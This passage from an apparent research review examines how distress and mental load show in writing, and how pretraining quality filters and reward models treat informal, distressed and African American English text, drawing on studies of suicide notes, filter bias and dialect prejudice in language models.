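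Sentences can also become simpler under mental load. Kemper, Herman and Lian (2003), in *The Costs of Doing Two Things at Once for Young and Older Adults*, had people answer questions while they walked, tapped their fingers or ignored background sounds. Young adults used shorter, grammatically simpler sentences, while older adults mostly spoke more slowly instead, so the same load can change different people's speech in different ways.

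Stress has a similar but not identical effect. In *Acute Stress Reduces Speech Fluency*, Buchanan, Laures-Gore and Duff (2014) compared speeches from a standard stress test with speeches from a milder version of it. People paused more under stress, especially if their heart rate and the stress hormone cortisol rose more, but they also produced more words. Kasl and Mahl (1965), in *The Relationship of Disturbances and Hesitations in Spontaneous Speech to Anxiety*, found that anxious topics increased restarts, repetitions, unfinished sentences and slips of the tongue, but not "ah". Broken sentences are therefore better evidence of anxiety than fillers, which may mean that someone is busy thinking.

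All four studies concern speech. A writer can pause for a minute before "how do i even tel her" without leaving a trace in the text, and people rarely type "uh" by accident. They can also delete a false start before sending. If the writer doesn't reread the message, repetitions and unfinished sentences are more likely to remain.

*Cognitive Overload and Orthographic Errors* (Fayol, Largy and Lemaire, 1994) tested writing by dictating French sentences to educated adults. Some sentences had a singular subject but a plural noun just before the verb, as in "the dog of the neighbors arrives". When the participants also had to remember a list of words or count clicks, they more often gave the verb a plural ending by mistake. The singular and plural endings usually sound the same in French, so writers have to apply the grammatical rule and can't go by ear.

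This is good evidence that mental load can produce written errors in people who know the rule. It is less clear that mental load produces errors like "tel", because the sentences were designed to cause one specific mistake, the participants wrote from dictation, and counting clicks is not like being in despair. English also has few silent verb endings, so the closest equivalents may be confusions such as "their" for "there", which autocorrect often misses.

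Recordings of suicidal people show little sign of the disruption that these experiments would predict. *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* found no significant difference in word count or sentence length between recordings made when veterans were suicidal and when they weren't. No language feature remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

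*Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression*, a study of Chinese speech, reports more fillers in people with a higher suicide risk. But this result comes from patients' answers to a question about suicide. Most of the 305 patients had no suicide risk, and many of them probably just said no, which leaves no room for a filler. The difference may only show that people with suicidal thoughts had more to say.

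### Calm writing by people in grave danger

Many people write calmly shortly before they kill themselves. *Emotional Content of Suicide Notes* analyzed notes from 165 suicides in Philadelphia over five years. More than half expressed positive feelings such as gratitude, affection and concern for others. Only 24% expressed hostility or other negative feelings, and 25% were neutral. Writers aged 45 and over showed less emotion than younger ones.

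In *Paradoxical positivity*, Leavitt, Hong and Walker compared the writings of 38 people who died by suicide with blogs. The suicide notes contained less distressed language than blogs about depression or suicidal thoughts, and less than even cooking blogs. A word-counting program can exaggerate such results, because it counts "love" as a positive word even in a desperate farewell. But an evaluator that relies on emotional vocabulary would make the same mistake.

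In one possible explanation that Jones and Bennell describe, someone who writes a genuine note may already have resolved the conflict over whether to die, and the decision can bring energy and clarity. The many instructions in genuine notes fit this account, since writing them requires thought about practical matters and other people. In the earlier studies that Jones and Bennell review, imitators more often used verbs for mental processes, such as "think", as if they were still working through the decision. This is an interpretation of the notes, and nobody could ask the people who wrote the genuine ones.

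Notes may also give a skewed picture of suicidal people. Shneidman found that only 12–15% of those who killed themselves in Los Angeles County left one, and people too overwhelmed to write are missing from every collection. Pestian and colleagues say that comparisons of people who did and didn't leave notes have consistently found no differences, but these usually rely on facts like age and marital status, not on the person's state in the final hours. People also write notes carefully, for their families to keep, and the same person might have sent much less orderly messages that evening.

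Correct spelling and a composed tone don't prove that a writer is safe. They aren't signs of danger either, because nearly all calm messages come from people who are fine.

### Which signs hold up

The table sorts the signs by how well the research supports them as effects of an acute crisis or mental load.

| Sign | Main evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| More anger, sadness or talk of suicide than is usual for that person | Text messages and phone typing before suicidal episodes | Well supported, though in small samples |
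| More pauses, repetitions and broken sentences | Experiments with a second task or stress | Well supported in speech, barely tested in messages |
| Shorter, simpler sentences | Imitated notes and young adults under load, but not men's notes against letters or veterans' speech | Thinly tested and mixed |
| More grammatical errors | French dictation with a second task | Plausible but thinly tested |
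| More spelling errors | No difference reported in suicide notes | Thinly tested, with no direct support |
| More "I" words as danger increases | Chat interviews and smartphone studies | Mostly contradicted |
| Visible distress in everyone at high risk | Suicide notes and one of five adolescents | Contradicted |

The best-supported sign of crisis in a person's writing is a change from their usual language. An evaluator that scores a single message can't detect that change. Anger that is ordinary for one person may be alarming in another, but the evaluator would give both the same score. Detecting the change would require earlier messages, which a crisis service may not have for a first-time user and which many people would not want a company to analyze.

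## Quality filters that choose training text

A quality filter screens a person's post months or years after they wrote it, as one page among billions. Most of those pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and developers discard most of that archive. Nobody seems to have measured how much distressed writing they discard, so the evidence here concerns dialect, topic, wealth and informal style.

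### Rules of thumb and word blocklists

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much text passes the filters of DataComp-LM (DCLM), an open project for building and comparing training sets. The first three rows show each rule applied alone to the raw crawl.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text left |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Pages that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
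| Repetition | Pages with few duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Common words | Pages with at least two occurrences of eight very common words | 50.4% |
| All rules of thumb | Pages that pass the rules above and several similar ones | 13% |
| Full pipeline | What remains after the removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The late-night message about the sister contains none of the common-word rule's eight words ("the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with"), so it would fail the rule if it stood alone on a page. The carefully edited version would fail too, since its only match is a single "and". Both fail because they are short, not because of spelling. In practice, a filter scores a whole page, so a forum post is kept or removed together with the replies beneath it.

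The repetition rule is meant to catch menus and machine-generated pages. Someone who typed the same sentence thirty times could trigger it, but repeating "i cant" once in a 24-word message probably wouldn't if the page were full of other text.

Word blocklists are blunter. The one used for C4, a popular training set, removed every page that contained even one word from a public list of obscenities (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*). If someone in despair swore once, the filter could remove the whole thread, including any good advice in the replies.

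The C4 blocklist removed a much larger share of pages in African American English than of pages overall. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports that the blocklist reduced C4 from about 395 million to 365 million pages, a loss of 8%. The number of pages that a dialect classifier labeled as African American English fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

Blocklists remove little compared with quality filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web text that mentions people with Wikipedia pages. The C4 blocklist removed 1.6% to 4.2% of the sentences, depending on the gender and origin of the person mentioned, while one of the quality filters removed 33% to 45%.

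### Perplexity and a second model trained on "bad" text

A perplexity filter needs only a language model and a cutoff. Developers usually train a small model on Wikipedia and discard the pages it predicts worst. Unlike the median rule that Seo and colleagues describe, this filter never discards a page for being too predictable. Encyclopedia articles rarely contain "I", so a Wikipedia model would probably predict "I can't go on like this" poorly, even with careful punctuation.

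Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking KenLM* that such a model can let polished advertising through because it is trained only on good text. They therefore trained a "good" model on 600,000 samples of academic papers and textbook-style writing, and a "bad" model on about 776,000 spam messages and a million Twitter posts, the latter as examples of informal writing. Because each model predicts a token from only the five before it, scoring 211 million web pages cost about $2.50.

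The two perplexities have different typical ranges, so Kim and colleagues first convert each to a z-score: the page's perplexity minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. They then combine them:

score = 0.7 × z(good) − 0.3 × z(bad)

Lower scores are better. Because of the minus sign, a page scores worse if it resembles spam or social media, which lowers its perplexity under the bad model. Suppose two pages are exactly average for the good model, so the first term is 0 for both. One resembles tweets so closely that its perplexity under the bad model is two standard deviations below average, and it scores 0 − 0.3 × (−2) = 0.6. The other looks less like a tweet than most pages do, so its perplexity under the bad model is one standard deviation above average, and it scores −0.3.

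The late-night message could score badly on both terms of the formula. It doesn't read like a textbook, and its missing capitals and apostrophes are common on Twitter. If the misspelling "tel" is rare in tweets too, both models give it a low probability, and the bad model's low probability counts slightly in the page's favor. The formula implies these effects, but Kim and colleagues didn't test them.

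Kim and colleagues tested how many educational pages the filter keeps, using another classifier's ratings to decide which pages are educational. When each filter kept the best-scoring 30% of pages, the two-model version retained 82% of the educational ones, compared with 71% for the good model alone and 55% for a Wikipedia model. Tweets were the most useful single source of bad text, ahead of spam and well ahead of hate speech. Kim and colleagues suggest that hate speech is too unlike ordinary web pages to help much.

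The test doesn't penalize discarding text that isn't educational. Kim and colleagues show an example of text the second model helped remove, a chatty paragraph in which a girl named Sydney tells Pop that she has everything handled. They call this "communication-style" content and consider it generally unsuitable for training. Cost kept them from training a large model on the filtered text, so they have no evidence that removing such paragraphs helps. Their tweets weren't a sample of distressed writing either, since the collections they cite include tweets by Donald Trump and Elon Musk and tweets about the stock market.

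### Classifiers that learn what "good" text looks like

Most recent pipelines end with a classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the procedure. The developer picks a small set of reference documents and a random sample of the crawl, converts every document into a list of numbers, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then scores the rest of the crawl, and the developer keeps the top few percent. With equal numbers of each kind in training, an ideal classifier would give a page this score:

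score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(crawl))

Here p(reference) is the probability of such a page among the reference documents, and p(crawl) is its probability in the crawl. A page three times as likely in the reference set as in the crawl scores 0.75. A page equally common in both scores 0.5, even if it is typical of the reference set. The classifier therefore gives higher scores to text that is unlike the ordinary web, and personal posts are a large part of the ordinary web.

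Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on text selected in this way. More selective filtering usually improved the models' answers to science questions, but often made the models worse at predicting the reference documents. The researchers conclude that the "quality" these classifiers detect is close to similarity of style or subject.

So the choice of reference documents matters a great deal. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, they were Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier was trained to predict those ratings. DCLM's classifier learned from chatbot-style instructions and a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. According to *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), FineWeb-Edu favors sites such as Britannica, while DCLM favors question-and-answer sites, including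 Reddit. A support thread that opens with "how do i even tel her" and continues with advice might score reasonably well on DCLM's filter and badly on FineWeb-Edu's.

The best-known study of whose writing gets filtered out is *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022). The researchers rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Because the newspapers are all of one genre, differences between them reflect the writers more than differences between, say, blogs and court rulings would.

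The filter scored opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and pieces about sports 25 points higher. Scores also rose by 9 points with each doubling of article length. After Gururangan and colleagues accounted for topic and length, articles with any first- or second-person pronouns scored 5 points lower than articles with none.

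That last result is the closest link to the research on depression, where "I" words are the best-supported marker. But the comparison was between articles with such pronouns and articles without them. Almost any diary or support post contains an "I", whether or not its author is depressed, so the result implies a penalty for personal writing in general. We can't tell from it whether a depressed person's extra pronouns lower the score further.

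Newspapers also scored higher where homes cost more, more adults had degrees and fewer people lived in the countryside, with a correlation of about 0.3 for each. Each effect was small when the other factors were held constant. A doubling of local home values went with a score 1 point higher, as did a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. Together, all the school and neighborhood factors explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

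Gururangan and colleagues then found that the filter's scores mostly did not match other measures of quality. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores barely correlated with the examiners' grades (r = 0.12). They depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 69 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. The travel essays tended to draw on personal experience.

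GPT-3's developers sampled pages according to their quality scores rather than discarding everything below a cutoff. A low score made a page less likely to be included, but some low-scoring pages still got in.

### Sixteen filters and African American English

Deas and colleagues ran the broadest test of how filters treat one variety of English. They first measured the share of documents in 12 open training sets that a classifier labeled as African American English. The share was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which is heavily filtered. FineWeb is a fairer comparison because it is the larger set from which FineWeb-Edu's pages were selected. Its share was 0.03%, so selection for educational value cut the share about thirtyfold.

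They then took equal numbers of documents in African American English and Standard American English from RedPajama-v2 and scored them with 16 filters. These included language detectors, a toxicity classifier, perplexity filters, GPT-3-style and DCLM-style classifiers, and language models prompted to rate quality. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the African American English documents. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written formally.

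This is weaker evidence of a penalty for dialect than it looks. The documents were not matched pairs. They differed in subject, and those in African American English were about a third shorter on average (510 against 785), which could have lowered their scores with some filters. Also, with about 235,000 documents, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

A more serious problem is the dialect classifier, which was trained on tweets. Three native speakers of African American English judged a sample of the C4 documents it had labeled. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents where the classifier was least confident, but in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The filter test used only documents that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be African American English. If RedPajama-v2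 resembles C4 in this respect, much of the "African American English" in the test was junk that a good filter should remove.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using three known sources: transcripts of conversations with African American speakers, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than either the tweets or the lyrics, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. The experiment had no comparison group in Standard American English, so it can't show a penalty for dialect. But it suggests that the filters penalize the grammar of African American English less than the slang and spellings of tweets and lyrics.

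The result suggests that disfluency alone may not lead the filters to penalize distressed writing, since natural conversation is also full of restarts and repetitions (although transcribers may have removed some of them). But typing errors and missing punctuation are more like what the filters penalized in tweets.

### Support threads, diaries and therapists' websites

No published study appears to have tested what quality filters do to mental-health forums, diaries or support threads. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest evidence. It collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to identify who ran each site, and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from the same site.

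A set of rules of thumb like those in the table removed 16% of pages from counselors' sites and 17% from psychotherapists' sites, compared with about 26% from individuals' sites overall and 42% from jewelry designers' sites. But a therapist's website is professional writing about distress, usually meant to attract clients, so the filters could keep all of it and still remove what the clients themselves write.

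Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters favored individuals' pages over organizations' pages, partly because many organizations' pages are short and full of product names. So the filters don't penalize all personal writing. The researchers had expected organizations to do better, since they can afford editors.

Blogs are probably closer to diaries. The rules of thumb removed only 19% of pages in a cluster of blog-like sites, one of the lowest rates for any topic, but some classifiers removed blog-like pages more often than pages overall. When Lucy and colleagues simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, three classifiers, including a copy of GPT-3's filter, removed between 16% and 21% of the blog-like ones. A classifier trained on Wikipedia removed about 20% of pages by people who described themselves as a "momma" or "mama", twice the overall rate.

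These results and the pronoun penalty make it plausible that classifiers modeled on GPT-3's discard a larger share of diaries and support threads than of text on average, but they don't show whether the more distressed ones are discarded first. A researcher could easily test this by running the same 16 filters on posts from a support forum, posts of similar length from a hobby forum, and copies of the support posts with the spelling corrected. Comparing the two forums would show how the filters treat the support forum's text in practice, and comparing the support posts with their corrected copies would isolate the effect of spelling.

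### What removal would change

Language models tend to be worse at predicting kinds of writing they have seen little of, as researchers have found with dialect. Developers often build reward models and safety classifiers on top of language models, so a gap in the training text could affect those too. There is some evidence of this for toxic language. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models on differently filtered text, and according to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the models trained without toxic pages were worse at recognizing toxicity. Models trained without crisis posts may also be worse at recognizing a crisis, but nobody has run that experiment.

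If filters keep therapists' pages and drop their clients' posts, a model will also learn more about distress from people who describe it than from people who are in it. Deas and colleagues found something similar with dialect. Annotators thought that about half of the C4 texts with features of African American English were probably not written by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing.

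Filtering at this first stage of training would not keep a chatbot from learning about distress, because even a harsh filter leaves novels, memoirs and news reports in which people despair. Developers can also add the missing text later. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) describes a data set for further training built from posts on Reddit mental-health forums and the replies to them. That data set has its own bias, because it includes only posts with at least three comments and so leaves out those that nobody answered.

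It is hard to say how far any of this applies to a particular chatbot. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent developers disclose less about filtering than earlier ones did. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, mention no strategy for filtering out harmful text.

Some people would be glad to have a filter discard their posts, because a support thread may contain names, places and details of an illness that a model could memorize and repeat. Longpre and colleagues found large amounts of personal information in pages that filters rate as low quality. Lucy and colleagues point out that people may not have agreed to the use of their writing. Those who posted on a forum while in acute distress have an unusually strong claim to be left out of training data.

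### The case for filtering, and for filtering less

Much of what filters remove is spam, pornography, boilerplate and product lists, and removing it saves a lot of money. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size on the same amount of text. The model averaged 51.6% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning when its text was cleaned only by rules and the removal of duplicates. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised this to 54.2% and DCLM's to 55.1%. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that training on pages chosen for their similarity to the questions in standard tests took less than a quarter of the computation needed to reach the same scores with unfiltered text.

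None of those tests measures how well a model understands someone in trouble. Developers choose filters by their effect on such scores, which wouldn't show whether a filter had damaged that ability. Filtering can also have other side effects that the scores don't reflect. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, removing low-quality pages improved question answering but made the models produce more toxic text.

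The advantage of heavy filtering shrinks as models grow. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best share of text to keep rose from the top 3% at a training budget of 10^20 arithmetic operations to the top 30% at 10^23, which is beyond the largest budget the study compared. A heavily filtered set is small, so a large model has to train on the same pages repeatedly and learns less each time.

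Mohri and colleagues tested whether a large enough model needs any filter. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from the raw crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on the raw sample and on each version until the models stopped improving or the budget ran out. They scored each model on how well it predicted three collections of clean text, including FineWeb-Edu, a test that should favor filtered training text. Small models did best with filtered text. For models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the raw crawl eventually beat all five filtered versions. Some models improved when the researchers added pages whose words were in random order.

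If large models can learn from text whose words have been shuffled, which is far more disordered than any late-night message, then untidiness is a poor reason to exclude distressed writing. But this result depends on having a lot of computation relative to the amount of text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole crawl would take about 10^30 operations to beat training on a version cleaned by rules of thumb. That is ten million times the 10^23 operations at which keeping 30% was best. Until they have that much computation, developers have good reason to keep filtering, though less strictly as their computing budgets grow. It is also unclear whether lighter filtering would make models better at understanding people in distress, since all three of the study's test collections consist of tidy prose.

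## Seventeen reward models tested on African American English

After filtering the training text, a developer typically uses human or AI preferences to teach the chatbot which replies people like, often through a reward model. Mire and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on how reward models respond to surface form, though they tested 17 models on African American English, not on distress. The models heavily penalized dialect that computer rules had produced but did not consistently penalize dialect that people had written.

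### How the test worked

Mire and colleagues used items from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. People judged which reply was better for some items, while for others the test's makers paired a strong language model's reply with a weak model's. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better reply higher, so random guessing would get 50% right. Mire and colleagues dropped items that contained program code, because respelling a command would break it, and kept 1,843.

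They then rewrote the prompts and replies with two sets of ten rules. The first set mostly changes grammar, so "What is identity theft?" becomes "What identity theft?" In an earlier validation on more than 2,500 sentence pairs, a majority of three African American English speakers judged each rule's changes acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. The second set imitates pronunciation through spelling, and linguistics students rated it only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness.

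Some of the respellings are hard to recognize as dialect or even as English. In Mire and colleagues' examples, "ways to manage" became "wase to manned", and "lift each other up" became "lift eat otha up". "Manned" and "eat" are real words with other meanings, so a reward model that scored these sentences lower might be penalizing nonsense rather than dialect.

To check the results on natural language, Mire and colleagues added 2,365 human-written pairs. Of these, 2,019 paired a tweet in African American English with its translation into Standard American English. The other 346 came from online sources and transcribed speech. None had a prompt, so they scored each text as if it were a reply to an empty message.

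Twelve of the 17 models are ordinary reward models. The other five are chatbots trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies but no separate reward model. These chatbots can still be used to score replies. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the chatbot gives a reply and the probability the same model gave it before preference training.

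### Lower accuracy and lower scores on rewritten text

In the first experiment, all 17 models were less accurate when rules were used to rewrite both the prompt and the replies in African American English. Average accuracy fell by 4 points, from 78% to 74%, with drops ranging from 1 to 7 points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Four points is a net loss of about 74 of the 1,843 items, since a model can also get some items right only in the rewritten version.

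The other two experiments compared scores for the same text in African American English and Standard American English. The table gives the effect size, d, which is positive when the Standard American English versions scored higher.

| Texts compared | Range of d across the 17 models | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench replies and their rewritten versions | 0.44 to 1.03 | 0.68 |
| Human-written pairs without prompts | −0.65 to 0.34 | −0.07 |
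| Standard and rewritten replies to standard prompts | 0.39 to 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Standard and rewritten replies to rewritten prompts | 0.34 to 0.85 | 0.57 |

If the differences between paired scores follow a bell curve, the standard version scores higher in about 67% of pairs at a d of 0.44 and in about 85% at a d of 1.03. These effects are large and consistent, but their size doesn't show what caused them.

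### The sick dog

The example closest to distress is the prompt "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?" Mire and colleagues report that one reward model, among the most accurate on standard text, chose a reply with emotional support in the standard version and a refusal in the dialect version.

This example is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the rules left the dog owner's question unchanged and altered only the supportive reply. That reply acknowledges that the owner wants to end the dog's suffering, but declines to say how or where to do it. The rules turned "information" into "infermation" and "euthanize" into "ufenize". The competing reply, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", contained nothing for the rules to change, and it scored higher.

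So the example shows that misspellings can eliminate a kinder reply's lead over a curt one, not that a reward model gives a dialect speaker a colder answer. This effect would rarely matter in ordinary training, because chatbots don't write "ufenize" unless someone asks them to.

The rules have more text to damage in a long reply than in a short one, which could account for part of the fall in accuracy. In three of the eight failures that Mire and colleagues list, the rules seem to have left the worse reply unchanged. One of these replies is "1234", in response to a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. Another is "22.5", the wrong answer to 45 divided by 9. The correct answer to the division lost its "is" and became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which a careful human might also mark down. But they picked these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell how common the problem is.

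Real features of dialect may account for part of the fall too. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, 2025) found that three grammatical rules explained most of the drop in language models' performance in several dialects. The rules were existential "it" (as in "it's a store on the corner" for "there's a store on the corner"), a missing "is" or "are", and "y'all". The first two appear in the rewritten RewardBench text. The study tested question-answering models, not reward models, but it suggests that a few grammatical features could cause much of the fall even if every word were spelled correctly.

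### What happened with human-written dialect

On the human-written pairs, six models scored Standard American English significantly higher, nine scored African American English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Many of the effects were tiny. With more than 2,000 pairs, even a d of 0.05 can be significant, although it means one version scores higher only about 52% of the time.

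The largest effects favored dialect. The three models that favored it most (d between −0.44 and −0.65) were all DPO chatbots, so the unusual way of computing their scores may be responsible. Without the five DPO models, the average d is practically zero (0.02).

The size of a model's penalty for text rewritten into dialect by rules also poorly predicted how it scored human-written dialect. The model with the smallest d on the rewritten text (0.44) had the largest on the human-written text (0.34), and the model with the largest d on the rewritten text (1.03) was close to neutral on the human-written text (0.08).

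Mire and colleagues also used a dialect classifier to measure how closely each text resembled African American English, and correlated this with its reward score. On the human-written texts, nine models gave lower scores to texts that resembled the dialect more closely, while the other eight gave them higher scores. Mire and colleagues argue that the nine models' results partly reconcile the two sets of results, but they don't reconcile them much when almost half the models show the reverse.

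The conflict has three plausible explanations: the unnatural rewriting, the format of the human-written texts, and the origin of each half of the pairs.

The dialect classifier's results support the first. It gave the better RewardBench replies an average probability of 0.06 of being African American English before rewriting and 0.10 afterwards. The human-written dialect texts averaged 0.39, and even their standard translations averaged 0.19. The large penalty therefore fell on texts that the classifier rated as unlikely to be dialect. The classifier was trained on tweets, so its scores may partly reflect how much a text resembles a tweet. Still, if the reward models were reacting mainly to dialect, the human-written texts should have lowered their scores more.

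However, the format of the human-written texts is a reason not to dismiss the penalty. Reward models learn to score an assistant's reply to a prompt, and a tweet with no prompt is unlike their usual input. Their scores for such texts may have little to do with how they would score dialect in a conversation.

Another difference between the two data sets is that the dialect text in RewardBench was derived from standard English originals, while the tweets were written in dialect and then translated into standard English. If a reward model tends to score derived text lower because it reads less naturally, that would exaggerate the penalty for dialect in RewardBench and hide such a penalty in the tweets.

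The large effects are better evidence of a penalty for strange spelling than for African American English. The human-written results make a large penalty shared by all reward models unlikely, but particular models may still have one. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) likewise reports that newer reward models favor different dialects depending on the topic. A better test would use replies that speakers of African American English wrote to real prompts, as Mire and colleagues recommend. Scoring text altered by only the grammar rules would also help, since their published results combine the two sets of rules.

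### Should an assistant answer in the user's dialect?

In the third experiment, the reward models gave higher scores to standard replies even when the prompt was in dialect. For 13 of the 17 models, this preference was slightly smaller after a dialect prompt than after a standard one. But scoring "information" above "infermation" doesn't show that a model disfavors dialect, and the human-written pairs couldn't be used as a check because they had no prompts.

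Mire and colleagues say this result steers the conversation toward mainstream English, and argue that it treats dialect speakers as peripheral users. But many of those speakers don't want a chatbot to imitate their dialect.

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, recruited 498 Black Americans who used African American English. The participants watched short videos and answered difficult questions about them, such as what color a woman's watch was. For each question, they could accept a suggestion from an assistant. One assistant wrote in Standard American English and the other in African American English. Participants preferred the Standard American English assistant (d = 0.44), trusted it somewhat more (d = 0.19) and accepted its suggestions slightly more often (d = 0.12). Some said the African American English assistant sounded like a joke or seemed to mock Black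 culture. Others enjoyed it, and one said its answers "felt more like me talking".

The task may have favored the standard assistant, since people may want a plain answer to a factual question. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of uses, asking 104 Black Americans about seven situations. They tended to want standard English in formal situations, such as email, and were more open to dialect in casual ones, such as text messages. Many wanted a setting that let them choose. In a separate task, 228 Black American annotators judged dialect written by language models to be about as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and mostly not mocking, so bad dialect alone doesn't explain the objection.

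Spelling seems to matter a great deal to how users rate a chatbot's dialect. In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), 12 university students who regularly used African American English rated conversations with chatbots that wrote in standard English or in light, medium or heavy dialect. The standard English chatbot scored best on every characteristic, including trustworthiness. The heavy-dialect chatbot did worst, and it differed from the others mainly in using far more phonetic respelling. In a second test with eight students, chatbots that spoke with an African American voice did better than one with a standard voice, unless their wording was in heavy dialect.

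Reward models that give respelled replies lower scores may therefore match the preferences of many dialect speakers, at least for written text. The drop in accuracy is still a problem, because a user who wants standard English also wants the better of two answers. Since no single preference suits everyone in these surveys, a setting chosen by the user would be a better guide than the reward model's average preference.

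### What training on such scores would do

A reward model affects a chatbot only through replies that the chatbot actually writes. In one training method, called RLOO, the chatbot writes several replies to the same prompt, and the reward model scores each one. The training then makes a reply more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the average of the others. With four replies that score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the calculation for the best is:

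2 − (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.33

The chatbot becomes more likely to write replies like that one and less likely to write replies like the worst one, for which the result is −1.33.

If one of the four replies is in dialect and the reward model takes a point off for that, the chatbot learns to avoid dialect. The penalty has no effect when all four are in standard English, as they usually would be. It is more serious if the reward model misreads a question written in dialect and gives the 2 to the wrong reply, because the chatbot then learns to give worse answers to people who write that way.

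Training may also leave prejudices untouched. The best-known evidence comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, the journal version of the work that brought matched pairs to language models. The researchers inserted a tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and measured the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The association of an adjective with dialect is the average, over all the pairs, of:

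log (probability after the dialect version / probability after the standard version)

An association of 0 means dialect makes no difference, and 0.1 means the adjective is about 10% more likely after the dialect version.

The prompts never mentioned the speaker's race, yet the models associated African American English with words like "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid". In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of African American English speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the top five adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive.

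Human feedback seemed to explain that contrast. The researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favorability of the adjectives linked openly to African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for the adjectives linked to dialect barely moved, from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback.

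*Aligning to What?* provides a more direct test, because its researchers did the preference training themselves. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B language model with three methods on a data set of helpful and harmless replies. One method, RLOO, used the same reward model that preferred the refusal in the sick-dog example. Before training, the model associated both very favorable and very unfavorable traits with dialect, and neutral ones with standard English. None of the methods changed that pattern much.

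Other variations did little better. When the researchers first trained the model on examples of good answers, as is common, later preference training changed its associations even less. They also trained the model on about 75,000 preference examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English, but the basic pattern remained. Meta's own chatbot version of Llama 3, which had much more extensive training, came closer to treating favorable and unfavorable traits alike, but it associated most traits of either kind with standard English, which the researchers regard as a new bias.

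In these small experiments, the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters and used preference data that weren't designed to reduce dialect prejudice. But the result fits later evidence that the prejudice persists. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* reports negative associations with African American English in nine of ten models when the speaker was a potential neighbor, and in all ten when the speaker was a potential roommate.

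More targeted training may work better. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method to reduce differences in how reward models treat groups of people. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* proposes counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, which aims to make a model respond the same way when only the dialect changes.

### From dialect to distress

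The largest effects in the study by Mire and colleagues concern the spelling of replies, so they have little relevance to distressed users, whose words are usually in the prompt. The relevant risk is that an untidy prompt leads the reward model to score the worse of two well-written replies higher.

The fall in accuracy suggests this risk but can't establish it, because the prompts and replies changed together. For the third experiment, Mire and colleagues scored standard replies to dialect prompts, but they report only how those scores compared with the scores for dialect replies. They don't report how often the models still picked the better of two standard replies, which would be more informative about distress than any effect size in the table.

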